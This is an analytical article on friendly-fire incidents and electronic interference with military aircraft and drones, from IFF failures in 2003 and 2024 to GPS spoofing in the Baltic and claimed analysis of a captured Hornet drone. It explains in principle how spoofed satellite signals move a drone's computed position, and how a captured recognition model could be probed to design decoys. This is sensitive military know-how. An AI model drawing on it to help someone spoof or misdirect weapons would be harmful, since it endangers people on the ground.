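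The attacker would have little control over the result. The Tornado was shot down because it was descending towards an isolated battery with overly broad criteria, and an enemy could hardly arrange all of that. Jamming over a wide area would also make many friendly aircraft stop replying at once, which could alert the crews. A missing reply alone is not supposed to justify an attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot says that pilots who get no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by eye. A Patriot crew can't do that at night with a minute to decide.

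### The safeguards since 2003, and how they failed in 2024

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warnings cover every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing and Mode 4 fixed. Mode 5, a newer form of encrypted IFF then in development, has since entered service.

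These measures would hinder a deliberate attacker to different degrees. An IFF check after take-off finds a broken set but cannot protect against jamming that starts an hour later. A return corridor lets the crew identify an aircraft even when its radio reply fails, although a false satellite signal could lead the aircraft out of the corridor. Data sharing gives the crew a second source of information, so the attacker has to corrupt or block both sources.

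The US Navy's cruiser Gettysburg had most of these protections on the night of 21 December 2024, when it was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning Navy F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both. Both aviators ejected from the first jet before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The table compares the Navy's findings with the problems of 2003.

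| Problem in 2003 | Proposed remedy | On the Gettysburg in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed | IFF checks in flight and better cockpit warnings | The ship's IFF had failed, and the people on watch did not know |
| Mode 4 IFF worked poorly | Repair Mode 4; later, replace it with Mode 5 | The ship's displays sometimes did not show Mode 5 replies |
| The Patriot battery lacked a wide picture of the airspace | More data sharing between air defence systems | Link 16, the network that connects ships and aircraft, went down for about three hours that evening |
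| The crew trusted the computer's classification | More control by operators | The captain decided to fire but had lost track of the situation |
| Planners had not allowed for Patriot positions when routing aircraft | Return corridors and closer planning | The ship took no part in planning that day's air strikes, and observers on board thought all the aircraft had landed |

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports from the investigation that the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Tornado's crew also died because operators trusted their equipment, though the Patriot crew relied on it to identify enemies rather than friends, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

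The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available. Leaving the decision to a person therefore did not solve the problem. In its summary, published by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, the Navy stresses poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Neither The War Zone nor Air Force Times mentions enemy jamming or hacking among the causes.

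The IFF software problem affected more than one ship, and a Navy officer told reporters it was "across the board". The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting the ships' combat software, and it has also started 15 training initiatives. An enemy who had known about the flaw could have exploited it simply by launching drones while American aircraft were landing.

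### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The fixes did not end such incidents. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said it was investigating the cause.

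That phrase suggests missiles fired from the ground, but people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, a single Kuwaiti jet may have fired three missiles. It was unclear whether the American aircraft had their IFF switched on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire but gives no findings on the cause.

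On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary finding two days later, Central Command attributed this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It is not clear whether anything hit the F-16, and the investigation continues. The official statements on the two incidents do not mention hacking or jamming, but they do not yet explain the mistakes.

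### Tower 22: an enemy drone that nobody assessed

A false identification can also protect an attacker. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, anonymous officials said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to the base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). Within about a week, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported another explanation in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. An initial military assessment had found that the drone might have flown too low for the defenders to detect.

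The Army's final investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, supports neither account. At about 5:31 in the morning, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team was using its best camera to follow the American drone as it came in to land, and nobody judged the object a threat or told people to take cover. The attack drone hit the living quarters four minutes later. Some of the crew told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

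The friendly drone had thus contributed by causing a distraction, not because the attacking drone was mistaken for it. The investigators also blamed poor training, exhaustion, confusion about who could give orders, and radars that could not tell whether an object was a drone. The base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, because the Army command for the region had refused a request for one four months earlier. The Army has since shortened night shifts from twelve hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base.

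The militia may have timed its drone to arrive during the landing, when the defenders' view of incoming threats was limited. If so, the militia got past the base's defences by watching the Americans' routine, without having to jam or hack anything.

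## Drones diverted by false satellite signals: Iran in 2011 and the Baltic in 2026

The air defence crews fired at friendly aircraft because they had the wrong information about what they saw, but a weapon can also hit the wrong place if its own position data is wrong. Many drones and missiles get their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake. Iran says it captured an American drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer said this was done with false signals. In 2026, dozens of Ukrainian attack drones meant for Russia flew into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, and Ukraine blames Russian electronic warfare.

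### How a receiver works out its position

A navigation satellite, such as those of the American GPS system, constantly broadcasts its own position and the time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled, and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but a drone's receiver has a much cheaper clock that is always slightly wrong. The error affects every distance in the same way:

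measured distance = true distance + (clock error × speed of light)

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second. If the receiver's clock is one microsecond fast, every satellite seems about 300 metres farther away than it is.

The four unknowns are therefore the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so signals from four satellites are enough to calculate the position and the exact time.

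### How a false signal moves the position

An attacker can imitate several satellites at once and choose the timing of each false signal. The attacker must shift the signals by different amounts, because the receiver treats an equal delay in all of them as an error in its own clock and computes the same position. To make a drone's position appear 300 metres too far east, the false signal for a satellite low in the east must arrive about a microsecond early, and the one for a satellite low in the west about a microsecond late. The timing for a satellite directly overhead hardly changes.

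When all the false signals come from one transmitter, they take the same time to reach the drone, and the receiver again treats that delay as an error in its clock. Every receiver that accepts the signals therefore computes the same false position, wherever it really is.

The drone's autopilot still works normally, but it steers from the wrong position. Suppose a drone is flying north towards a target 100 km away. If the false signal places it 100 km east of the target, the autopilot turns the drone west and keeps it flying west for as long as the receiver reports that position.

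Choosing where the drone comes down is much harder. A one-way attack drone that relies on satellite navigation dives when its computed position matches its programmed target. If the computed position is always 40 km too far east, the drone will dive 40 km west of its target. To make it hit a particular building, an attacker therefore has to know or guess the programmed target and keep adjusting the false signal as the drone moves.

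Designers can defend drones against false signals in several ways. Military satellite signals contain an encrypted code that an attacker cannot generate without the key, although an attacker may be able to record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Inertial sensors measure the drone's movements, so the software can reject a satellite position that suddenly jumps by several kilometres when the sensors measured no such movement. A false signal that moves the position slowly is harder to detect because it looks like the ordinary drift of the inertial sensors. Some drones can also compare camera images of the ground with stored maps. Radio signals cannot alter either, but the method works badly over open water, in cloud or when snow covers the landmarks. A jammer can still block the satellite signals despite all these measures.

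### The RQ-170 in Iran, 2011

In early December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone, near Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border. Early reports said that Iran had shot it down. The Iranian government then announced that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it with little damage.

The United States at first said only that it had lost control of a drone flying over western Afghanistan. Officials later acknowledged that the aircraft belonged to the CIA, and President Obama asked Iran to return it, but Iran refused. The United States never confirmed Iran's account of how it captured the drone. A senior American official told The Washington Post, "We have no indication that it was brought down by hostile fire", which is consistent with either an electronic attack or a malfunction.

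An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran jammed the drone's control links, so that it had to rely on its autopilot and GPS. According to the engineer, Iran then sent false GPS signals, and the drone landed in Iran while its computer calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan.

American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors rather than GPS. The drone could also have used encrypted GPS signals. Spoofing might still have worked if the drone's software corrected the inertial position with satellite data and accepted unencrypted signals when the encrypted ones failed, but the public does not know whether it did either.

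The state of the wreck does not show why the drone came down. Iranian television showed a drone with little visible damage except to its left wing. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought this ruled out an engine or navigation failure, and that the cause was either an electronic attack or a fault in the control system. But some American officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, said the aircraft had a problem and landed where it wasn't supposed to.

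Whatever the method, the damage was soft because the drone struck nobody. But the United States lost more than the aircraft itself, as Iran later built drones that resemble the RQ-170. In February 2018, Israel shot down one that Israeli media described as largely based on the captured design. Iran's semi-official news agency Tasnim had reported in 2016 that this type could carry four guided bombs.

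### The University of Texas test, 2012

In June 2012, six months after the capture, Todd Humphreys and a group of students from the University of Texas at Austin showed that spoofing could take over at least a simple drone. They tested their equipment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on the university's own Hornet Mini, a small civilian helicopter drone that used unencrypted GPS along with other sensors.

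The transmitter stood on a hilltop roughly 600 metres away. While the drone hovered, the team sent false signals indicating that it was climbing. The autopilot compensated by descending, and the drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash.

The test showed that an attacker could move a drone in flight by radio alone, even when it carried sensors besides GPS. It did not reproduce what Iran claimed. The team knew exactly where the drone was, the drone was hovering nearby, and it dived rather than landing where the team chose. The RQ-170 was also a military aircraft with better navigation. The Texas test made Iran's account more plausible, but the account remains unproven.

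### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland, 2026

In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, especially Ust-Luga and Primorsk. Its drones soon began crashing in nearby countries. Wikipedia's *2026 Ukrainian drone incursions into the Baltic states* lists a crash in Lithuania on 23 March and crashes in Latvia and Estonia two days later. The drone in Estonia hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, about 2 km from the Russian border. On 29 March two drones fell near Kouvola in Finland, and one of them had an unexploded warhead.

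The most damaging strike came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace. One exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border, damaging four empty tanks but injuring nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them. If Sybiha is right, this was hard damage, because interference made a weapon strike civilian property in a friendly country.

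The drones did more political than physical damage. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the failure to stop them. The dispute split the governing coalition, and the prime minister announced her resignation on 14 May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. Livingstone (2026) reported in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that it was the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. Estonia's allies had to destroy a friendly country's weapon because it endangered people on the ground, not because the pilot had misidentified it, as the Patriot crew misidentified the Tornado. The next day an alert over another drone closed Vilnius airport and sent Lithuania's parliament into shelters.

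The incursions continued on the night of 10 to 11 November, when at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). On 27 November Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruding drone, but the interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

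By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had come down in the country, according to Defence Minister Martin Herem in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). There is no equally current total for the whole region. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), published in May, covers incidents since the start of 2025 and includes Russian drones and drones of unknown origin.

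The Baltic incidents are nevertheless the clearest case of weapons straying onto friendly territory while an enemy was interfering with navigation. They happened repeatedly, and Ukraine has admitted that some of the drones were its own. Unlike the unarmed RQ-170, these drones carried explosives and were on their way to attack. Russia would not have needed a password, a copy of the software or access to a Ukrainian network to send them off course, because the interference reaches a drone through the antenna it uses to navigate.

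### Spoofing, jamming or a wrong route

Heavy interference with satellite signals in the countries neighbouring Russia is well established, but what happened to each drone is less clear. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius of Lithuania's communications regulator said that Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, had 36 spoofing antennas, up from three in early 2025. He put their range at 450 km but did not explain how the regulator had measured it. Russia has often denied interfering with navigation in Europe.

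Livingstone cites these figures and writes that, according to Lithuania, Russia is using spoofing to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. Kuliesius did not make that claim in his remarks to Reuters. He described the transmitters and their effects on navigation and mobile phone networks, and mentioned Ukrainian drones only to say that the interference rises sharply during their attacks.

A transmitter's range depends on the aircraft's height, because signals at satellite navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth hides low-flying aircraft from a distant transmitter. A standard estimate of the maximum range in kilometres is 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the transmitter's and aircraft's heights in metres. For a transmitter on a 50-metre mast, this gives about 440 km for an airliner at 10,000 metres, which is close to the Lithuanian figure,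 but only about 70 km for a drone at 100 metres.

Rēzekne is more than 300 km from Kaliningrad, so a drone there would have to be above about 4,000 metres to receive a signal from such a mast. The 36 antennas in Kaliningrad are therefore not enough to explain the strike on the depot. Unusual weather can carry radio signals farther, and Russia may have used transmitters closer to the drones' route.

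Herem listed possible causes other than interference, each of which would leave different traces: human or technical errors in setting the route, and the effects of Russian air defences, which can be electronic or physical.

| Possible cause | What the drone would do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Fly steadily towards the wrong place | Recorded satellite positions that disagree with the inertial sensors or with radar tracks |
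| Jamming | Drift as inertial errors add up, or follow its instructions for a lost signal | A record of lost satellite reception before it left its route |
| Wrong route | Follow its programmed course accurately | A mistaken waypoint in its memory or in the planning files |
| Damage from air defences | Lose height, turn erratically or fly on with faulty controls | Fragment holes, or a sudden failure in the flight record |

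Neither Ukraine nor the countries where the drones fell have released flight records of this kind to support their public statements. Officials also describe the cause differently. Sybiha speaks of deliberate diversion, while Jonatan Vseviov, the top civil servant in Estonia's foreign ministry, told the Kyiv Independent that the drones came because of "Russian jamming". Finland's prime minister also suspected jamming. The difference matters because jamming does not give a drone a false position to steer by.

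A small heading error would have been enough to cause some of the crashes. Over 900 km, a three-degree error puts a drone about 47 km off course, roughly the distance between Ust-Luga and the Auvere power station. A jammed drone with imperfect inertial sensors could make such an error without any spoofing. Other flights are harder to explain. On 11 November one drone reached Estonia after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem said there was no confirmed explanation for it.

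Russian officials say instead that the Baltic states let Ukraine attack through their airspace. The three governments deny this. Ukraine told Estonia it had not planned any routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the recovered drone parts had not shown otherwise.

### Were the drones aimed?

Even proof of spoofing would not show that Russia chose what the drones hit. It might have sent false signals to protect its ports and not cared where the drones went afterwards. It might have pushed them towards NATO countries in general. Or it might have picked the depot in Rēzekne, which would require the detailed control described above.

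The most direct evidence of intent comes from Ukraine. On 31 March Sybiha said Ukrainian intelligence indicated that Russia was deliberately redirecting drones towards the Baltic states and Finland to raise tensions (Kyiv Independent's *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (2026)). Höller calls Sybiha's later statement about Latvia the strongest public confirmation of this tactic so far. But Sybiha did not publish the intelligence, and Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, since the alternative is that its own drones or planners were at fault.

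Russia benefited from the incidents. Its foreign intelligence service accused Latvia of hosting Ukrainian drone crews and threatened the country, and former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic states invoke NATO's mutual defence clause against Ukraine. Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, worried that more incidents would weaken support for Ukraine. These benefits give Russia a motive to divert drones, but it could have exploited accidental crashes just as easily. The rise in interference during Ukrainian attacks is also ambiguous, because Russia most needs to defend itself then.

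The flights look more scattered than aimed. Herem pointed out that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia, so the 39 entries represent at most about 2 per cent of them. Most of the 39 stayed in Estonian airspace for only minutes. Elsewhere, drones fell in fields and lakes, and one exploded when it hit Lake Drīdzis in Latvia. The hits on the oil depot and the power station are more suspicious, because a drone falling at random would be more likely to land in a forest. But two hits are too few to establish a pattern, especially since a drone that hits a power station is much more likely to be noticed than one that sinks in a bog.

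The available evidence therefore supports the view that Russia diverted drones much better than the view that it chose their targets. On the scale of five effects, Russia probably blocked or diverted some of these drones. Repeated hits on valuable sites far from the planned routes would be evidence of the last step, choosing targets. So would flight records showing that someone had adjusted the false signal to bring a drone down at a particular spot.

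### Who answers for a redirected weapon

Ukraine launched the drones and apologised for some of the crashes, while Baltic officials blame Russia for starting the war that brought the drones there. Legal responsibility depends on more specific facts. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* considers hypothetical cases in which two states are at war and one interferes with the other's missiles. It relies on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which defines an attack as a violent act "against the adversary", even when committed in defence.

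In one scenario, the defending state hacks an incoming missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood in the country that launched it. CCDCOE concludes that this is a new attack and that the defender has broken the ban on attacking civilians. The defender knew what the missile would do, even if it wanted only to save its own people. It has a duty to protect its civilians, but only by feasible means, and CCDCOE argues that an unlawful attack cannot count as one.

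Responsibility is less clear when neither side has full control. In another scenario, both states struggle for control of a missile until it crashes in the defender's own territory, and investigators cannot tell who was steering it at the end. The defender's hack is not an attack in the legal sense, because it was not directed against the adversary. The defender may still share responsibility if it could foresee that interfering would endanger its own civilians. The state that launched the missile may also be at fault if it neglected to protect the control system against hacking. CCDCOE thinks the duty to take feasible precautions should cover this, but concedes that states have not explicitly accepted such a rule.

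In a third case, the defender has a motive like the one Ukraine attributes to Russia. A missile is already heading for civilians by mistake, and the defender alters its course slightly to accuse the attacker of a war crime. Under CCDCOE's analysis, the defender caused the resulting deaths, even though the missile might have killed as many people without the hack.

These cases are only a partial guide to Rēzekne, because they concern hacked missiles, and a state that jams or spoofs a drone may have much less control over where the drone lands. Latvia is also not a party to the war. If Russia knowingly sent a drone there, it is doubtful whether this was an act "against the adversary", so Latvia might have to rely on other law, such as the rules protecting a state's sovereignty. If Russia only jammed drones to defend a port, the case against it would depend on whether it could foresee the danger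 to its neighbours and had a feasible way to reduce that danger.

Foresight also counts against Ukraine, which knew after the first crashes in March that its drones could end up in friendly countries. Under CCDCOE's interpretation of the duty to take precautions, Ukraine should make the drones' navigation as resistant to interference as feasible. Estonia's then defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had publicly urged Kyiv to tighten its control over the drones, and his Polish counterpart said on 21 May that Ukraine "must be more precise".

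## Attacks on drone software and networks in the Russia-Ukraine war

Spoofing attacks a drone through its navigation antenna. In the Russia-Ukraine war, attackers have also targeted computer systems, including operators' accounts, the servers that distribute drone software, and the guidance computers inside captured aircraft. They have watched missions and shut down servers, and Russia says it has gained access to the control system of an AI-guided drone. But there is no publicly confirmed case of either side seizing a drone in flight and using it to strike its owners.

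### Watching missions through operators' accounts

From at least mid-2025 until February 2026, Ukrainian hackers from a group called Fenix read Russian drone operators' screens and chats. They worked with InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence community that made the operation public on 20 February. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus's cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants*, the hackers broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel and, from there, got into the systems that attack drone crews use to monitor flights, where they could see routes, missions and internal messages. In one screenshot, an operator reports that a drone took off normally at 11:08 and is heading for Chernihiv.

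The hackers could not control the drones, likely because a monitoring system only has to display information, while commands may travel over a separate link with its own keys.

InformNapalm says the hackers passed everything to Ukraine's forces, who used it to intercept drones and to strike launch sites, command posts and positions of Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit. If so, the intrusion harmed Russian forces by helping Ukraine use its own weapons, without altering any Russian ones. An intruder might also choose not to interfere with drones in order to stay hidden. These hackers took care to hide their presence, and a drone that suddenly turned around would have given them away.

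Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* gives the same account, but both outlets rely on InformNapalm, so they count as one source. Some physical evidence supports the account. The operators' software and chats contained data on a numbered series of drones, and drones from that series later turned up in Poland and on a Latvian beach. This suggests that the hackers had real Russian data, but it cannot confirm InformNapalm's further claim that Russia flew drones into Poland in September 2025 to test Belarusian mobile phone masts as a data link. Russia says those drones strayed.

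In 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of targeting Delta, its command and control software, with malware designed to steal information, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Delta combines data from drones, satellites and cameras into one picture of the battlefield. An intruder who could alter that picture, not just read it, might cause friendly fire. Ukrainian officials said that they stopped the 2022 campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, but that attacks on Delta continue.

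### Shutting down the servers behind modified drones

Both armies fly small quadcopters made by DJI, a Chinese company that opposes their military use and has stopped selling to either country. Troops get them through third parties and replace the firmware, the software that runs the hardware, to remove the manufacturer's limits on where and how high the drones can fly. The servers used to write and distribute the new firmware are a target.

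On 8 February 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced an attack on Russian drone control software in *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024). The software let operators set up their controllers, send video to a command post and fly a drone from a computer. It depended on web servers for what the agency called a "friend-or-foe" system. According to the agency's preliminary information, the servers stopped working, and the system then treated all the software as "foreign" and denied the operators access. The agency thought it was "probably" impossible to control the drones from their remotes, and said the Russians were trying to switch to manual control.

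The agency describes the friend-or-foe system that failed as a check on who could use the software. It seems to have had a different job from the IFF system whose faults contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003, because it did not identify aircraft or soldiers for a crew to spare. Its failure locked the operators out, which is soft damage.

Even the lockout is only the agency's claim. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, Russian cybersecurity expert Oleg Shakirov identifies the target as COS Project, a volunteer group that makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. He writes that users could not update their controllers through its servers, which is less serious than losing control of a drone in flight and possibly losing the drone. The attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, which can take a server offline without giving the attackers access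 to its software, though Shakirov does not rule out other methods. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, also claimed credit.

In July 2025 unknown attackers got further into a second Russian project, known as "1001" after its firmware. Service centres install the firmware on drones using specially prepared laptops, or terminals, which the developers supply and update from a central server. The attackers got into the project's servers, displayed a false message on terminals across the network and then switched the servers off. The developers told the service centres to disconnect their terminals, which left the centres unable to modify more drones.

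By the end of May 2025, the network claimed to have modified 250,000 drones, and Shakirov calculates that it had been adding about 560 a day that spring. The drone analyst Sam Bendett had questioned an earlier total because nobody outside the project could verify it. If the daily figure is roughly right, the interruption deprived Russia of several hundred modified drones a day, minus any that other firmware projects could replace.

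This intrusion came closer than any other known in the war to giving an attacker control of many drones at once. If the attackers had replaced the firmware with a backdoored version, the service centres might have installed it and handed the drones to troops who trusted them. The developers said they checked the firmware installed during the previous week and found no changes, and The Record quotes them as calling the risk of malicious code "extremely low". The developers had an interest in reassuring their users, but no report of sabotaged drones has contradicted them.

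The false messages also make a hidden backdoor less likely, because they revealed the break-in. An attacker who had secretly altered the firmware would have had good reason to avoid detection until the drones reached the front. These attackers either could not change the firmware or preferred to cause immediate disruption.

### Cutting off Russia's Starlink terminals

The largest known case of blocking required no hacking. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, works only with terminals that its network accepts, so SpaceX can block particular ones remotely. Russian forces had been using thousands of terminals without authorisation to coordinate troop movements and drone strikes in places where other communications were unreliable or easy to jam. In February 2026, Ukrainian officials arranged to have these terminals deactivated. Online.UA credits an agreement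 between Musk and Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister.

American military officials said the effect on Russian forces was "temporarily yet significantly" disruptive, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026). During the same quarter, Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres in and around the Dnipropetrovsk region, its first net gain of territory since 2023.

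The inspector general reports that the gains came after the cut-off but does not estimate how much of the ground Ukraine would have retaken anyway. According to Online.UA, the Kremlin's restrictions on the messaging service Telegram also disrupted Russian troops' coordination at the time. Ukraine's advantage did not last. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in March that Russia still had a more effective command and control system than Ukraine, and Russia began a new offensive at the end of that month.

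With those reservations, the cut-off's military consequences are better documented than those of any server attack in the war. The American assessment comes from outside the two armies, although the United States supports Ukraine. Russian units lost a service that they had come to rely on and that a foreign company controlled, but no Russian weapon struck Russian troops.

Ukraine depends on the same company. Its troops have put Starlink terminals on some of their own attack drones, among them the American-made Hornet.

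Ukraine also attacked the ground equipment that carries Russia's commands. On 27 February, Fedorov and Serhiy Beskrestnov, a defence ministry adviser, confirmed that Ukraine had destroyed relay stations in Belarus that connected Russian operators to Shahed attack drones in flight (DroneXL, 2026). The drones form a mesh network, passing signals to one another, so a single relay can serve many of them. Without the link, a Shahed can still fly to coordinates entered before launch.

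### The Hornet, captured in May and "hacked" in December

The Hornet is a one-way attack drone that Ukraine uses to hunt supply vehicles far behind the front. It has a wingspan of just over two metres and costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000. According to Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky*, its software can recognise particular kinds of vehicle, including the buhanka, a Russian van, and home in on them without an operator.

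In May 2026 Russian forces captured a Hornet drone and took it apart. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that the Russians had worked out how the hardware was built but did not have the software that makes the drone effective. The outlet's daily news summary, *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1549*, said that the drone's secrets "stay safe".

A drone that finds targets without an operator has to carry its program and recognition model on board, so anyone who captures its computer intact has a copy of both. Designers can encrypt the memory to make the copy unreadable, or make the computer erase its keys when someone opens it, but neither measure can guarantee that a well-equipped laboratory will still be unable to read the copy after months of trying. It is not publicly known which of these protections the Hornet has.

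On 6 December Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, told the state news agency TASS that engineers had opened the "brains" of the Ukrainian Hornet drone. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026), an article on the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that the engineers used a flight simulation and what Kuzyakin called neural network hacking algorithms. They put the drone's computer into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew imaginary missions and attacked imaginary targets until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they also gained access to communication protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian military used.

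The claim is plausible but unsupported. Running a captured computer in a simulation is an established way to study it, and Russia had held at least one Hornet for more than six months. But the Russian reports all repeat Kuzyakin's account, and his company benefits from the publicity. He offered no code, recordings or technical details that an outsider could check.

Kuzyakin did not claim that Russia could hijack Hornet. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) describes the purpose of the hack as learning from the American developers' achievements and mistakes to build better Russian drones. Another Russian commentator, Yuri Knutov, likewise said in Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) that the hack would make it possible to copy American technology.

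### What a captured computer can reveal

Kuzyakin had already described the Hornet's behaviour in October, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). In his account, the drone does not have its current coordinates, but it does have its starting point and the direction and distance to fly. When it reaches the right road, it turns to follow the route in its stored map and switches on its recognition system, which searches for the types of object in its database.

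If this is correct, the computer holds several kinds of information that would help an enemy in different ways.

| What the computer may hold | What an enemy could do with it | What would make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and routes | Learn which roads the drones search and perhaps where they take off | New routes |
| The recognition model and its list of targets | Find out what the drone attacks, and design camouflage or decoys | A retrained model, if the new one does not make the same mistakes |
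| Program code | Look for flaws in how the drone handles commands, images or updates | A correction in every copy |
| Encryption keys and passwords | Read messages or pose as an authorised sender | New keys, or separate keys for each drone |

The simulation would be particularly useful for studying the recognition model. Engineers could show the model thousands of artificial scenes and record which vehicles it attacked. They might find that a net, a coat of paint or a different roof shape hides a van from it. They could test camouflage this way without revealing their work to Ukraine or losing vehicles and drivers in tests on real roads.

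This knowledge would mostly help Russia make the drone miss or hit a decoy. Turning it against Ukrainian troops would be much harder. According to Kuzyakin, the Hornet starts searching only after it reaches a programmed road, which would normally be in Russian-held territory. A decoy there could draw it to another spot nearby but could not send it back to Ukrainian-held territory. To make it attack Ukrainian vehicles, someone would have to change its starting point, direction or route before launch, or find a flaw that lets them change these in flight.

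How much a captured drone reveals about the others depends on what they have in common. Someone who extracts the key from one Hornet could use it against all of them if they share it, but only against that drone if each has its own. Most Hornets probably run the same recognition model, though, because training and testing a separate one for each drone would be expensive.

Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* cites a defence source who told Janes in early September that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months. That is about 110 a day. If all of them shared a secret, extracting it would be worth months of laboratory work. But each drone flies only once, so the stock turns over quickly. The manufacturer can put new keys and software into the next batch without recalling old aircraft, and what Russia learned from a drone captured in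 May may have been partly out of date by December.

### Has anyone turned a captured drone on its owners?

Ukrainian soldiers have apparently taken over a Russian drone in flight at least once. According to The Insider's *The AFU intercept quadcopter launched by the Russian military*, they intercepted a Mavic, a DJI quadcopter, and landed it rather than attacking anyone with it. The evidence is stronger than usual because it comes from the side that lost the drone. Alexander Sladkov, a correspondent for Russian state media, published a video of the incident and attributed the interception to Ukrainian electronic warfare specialists. The video shows him watching the quadcopter fly away but doesn't prove who was controlling it.

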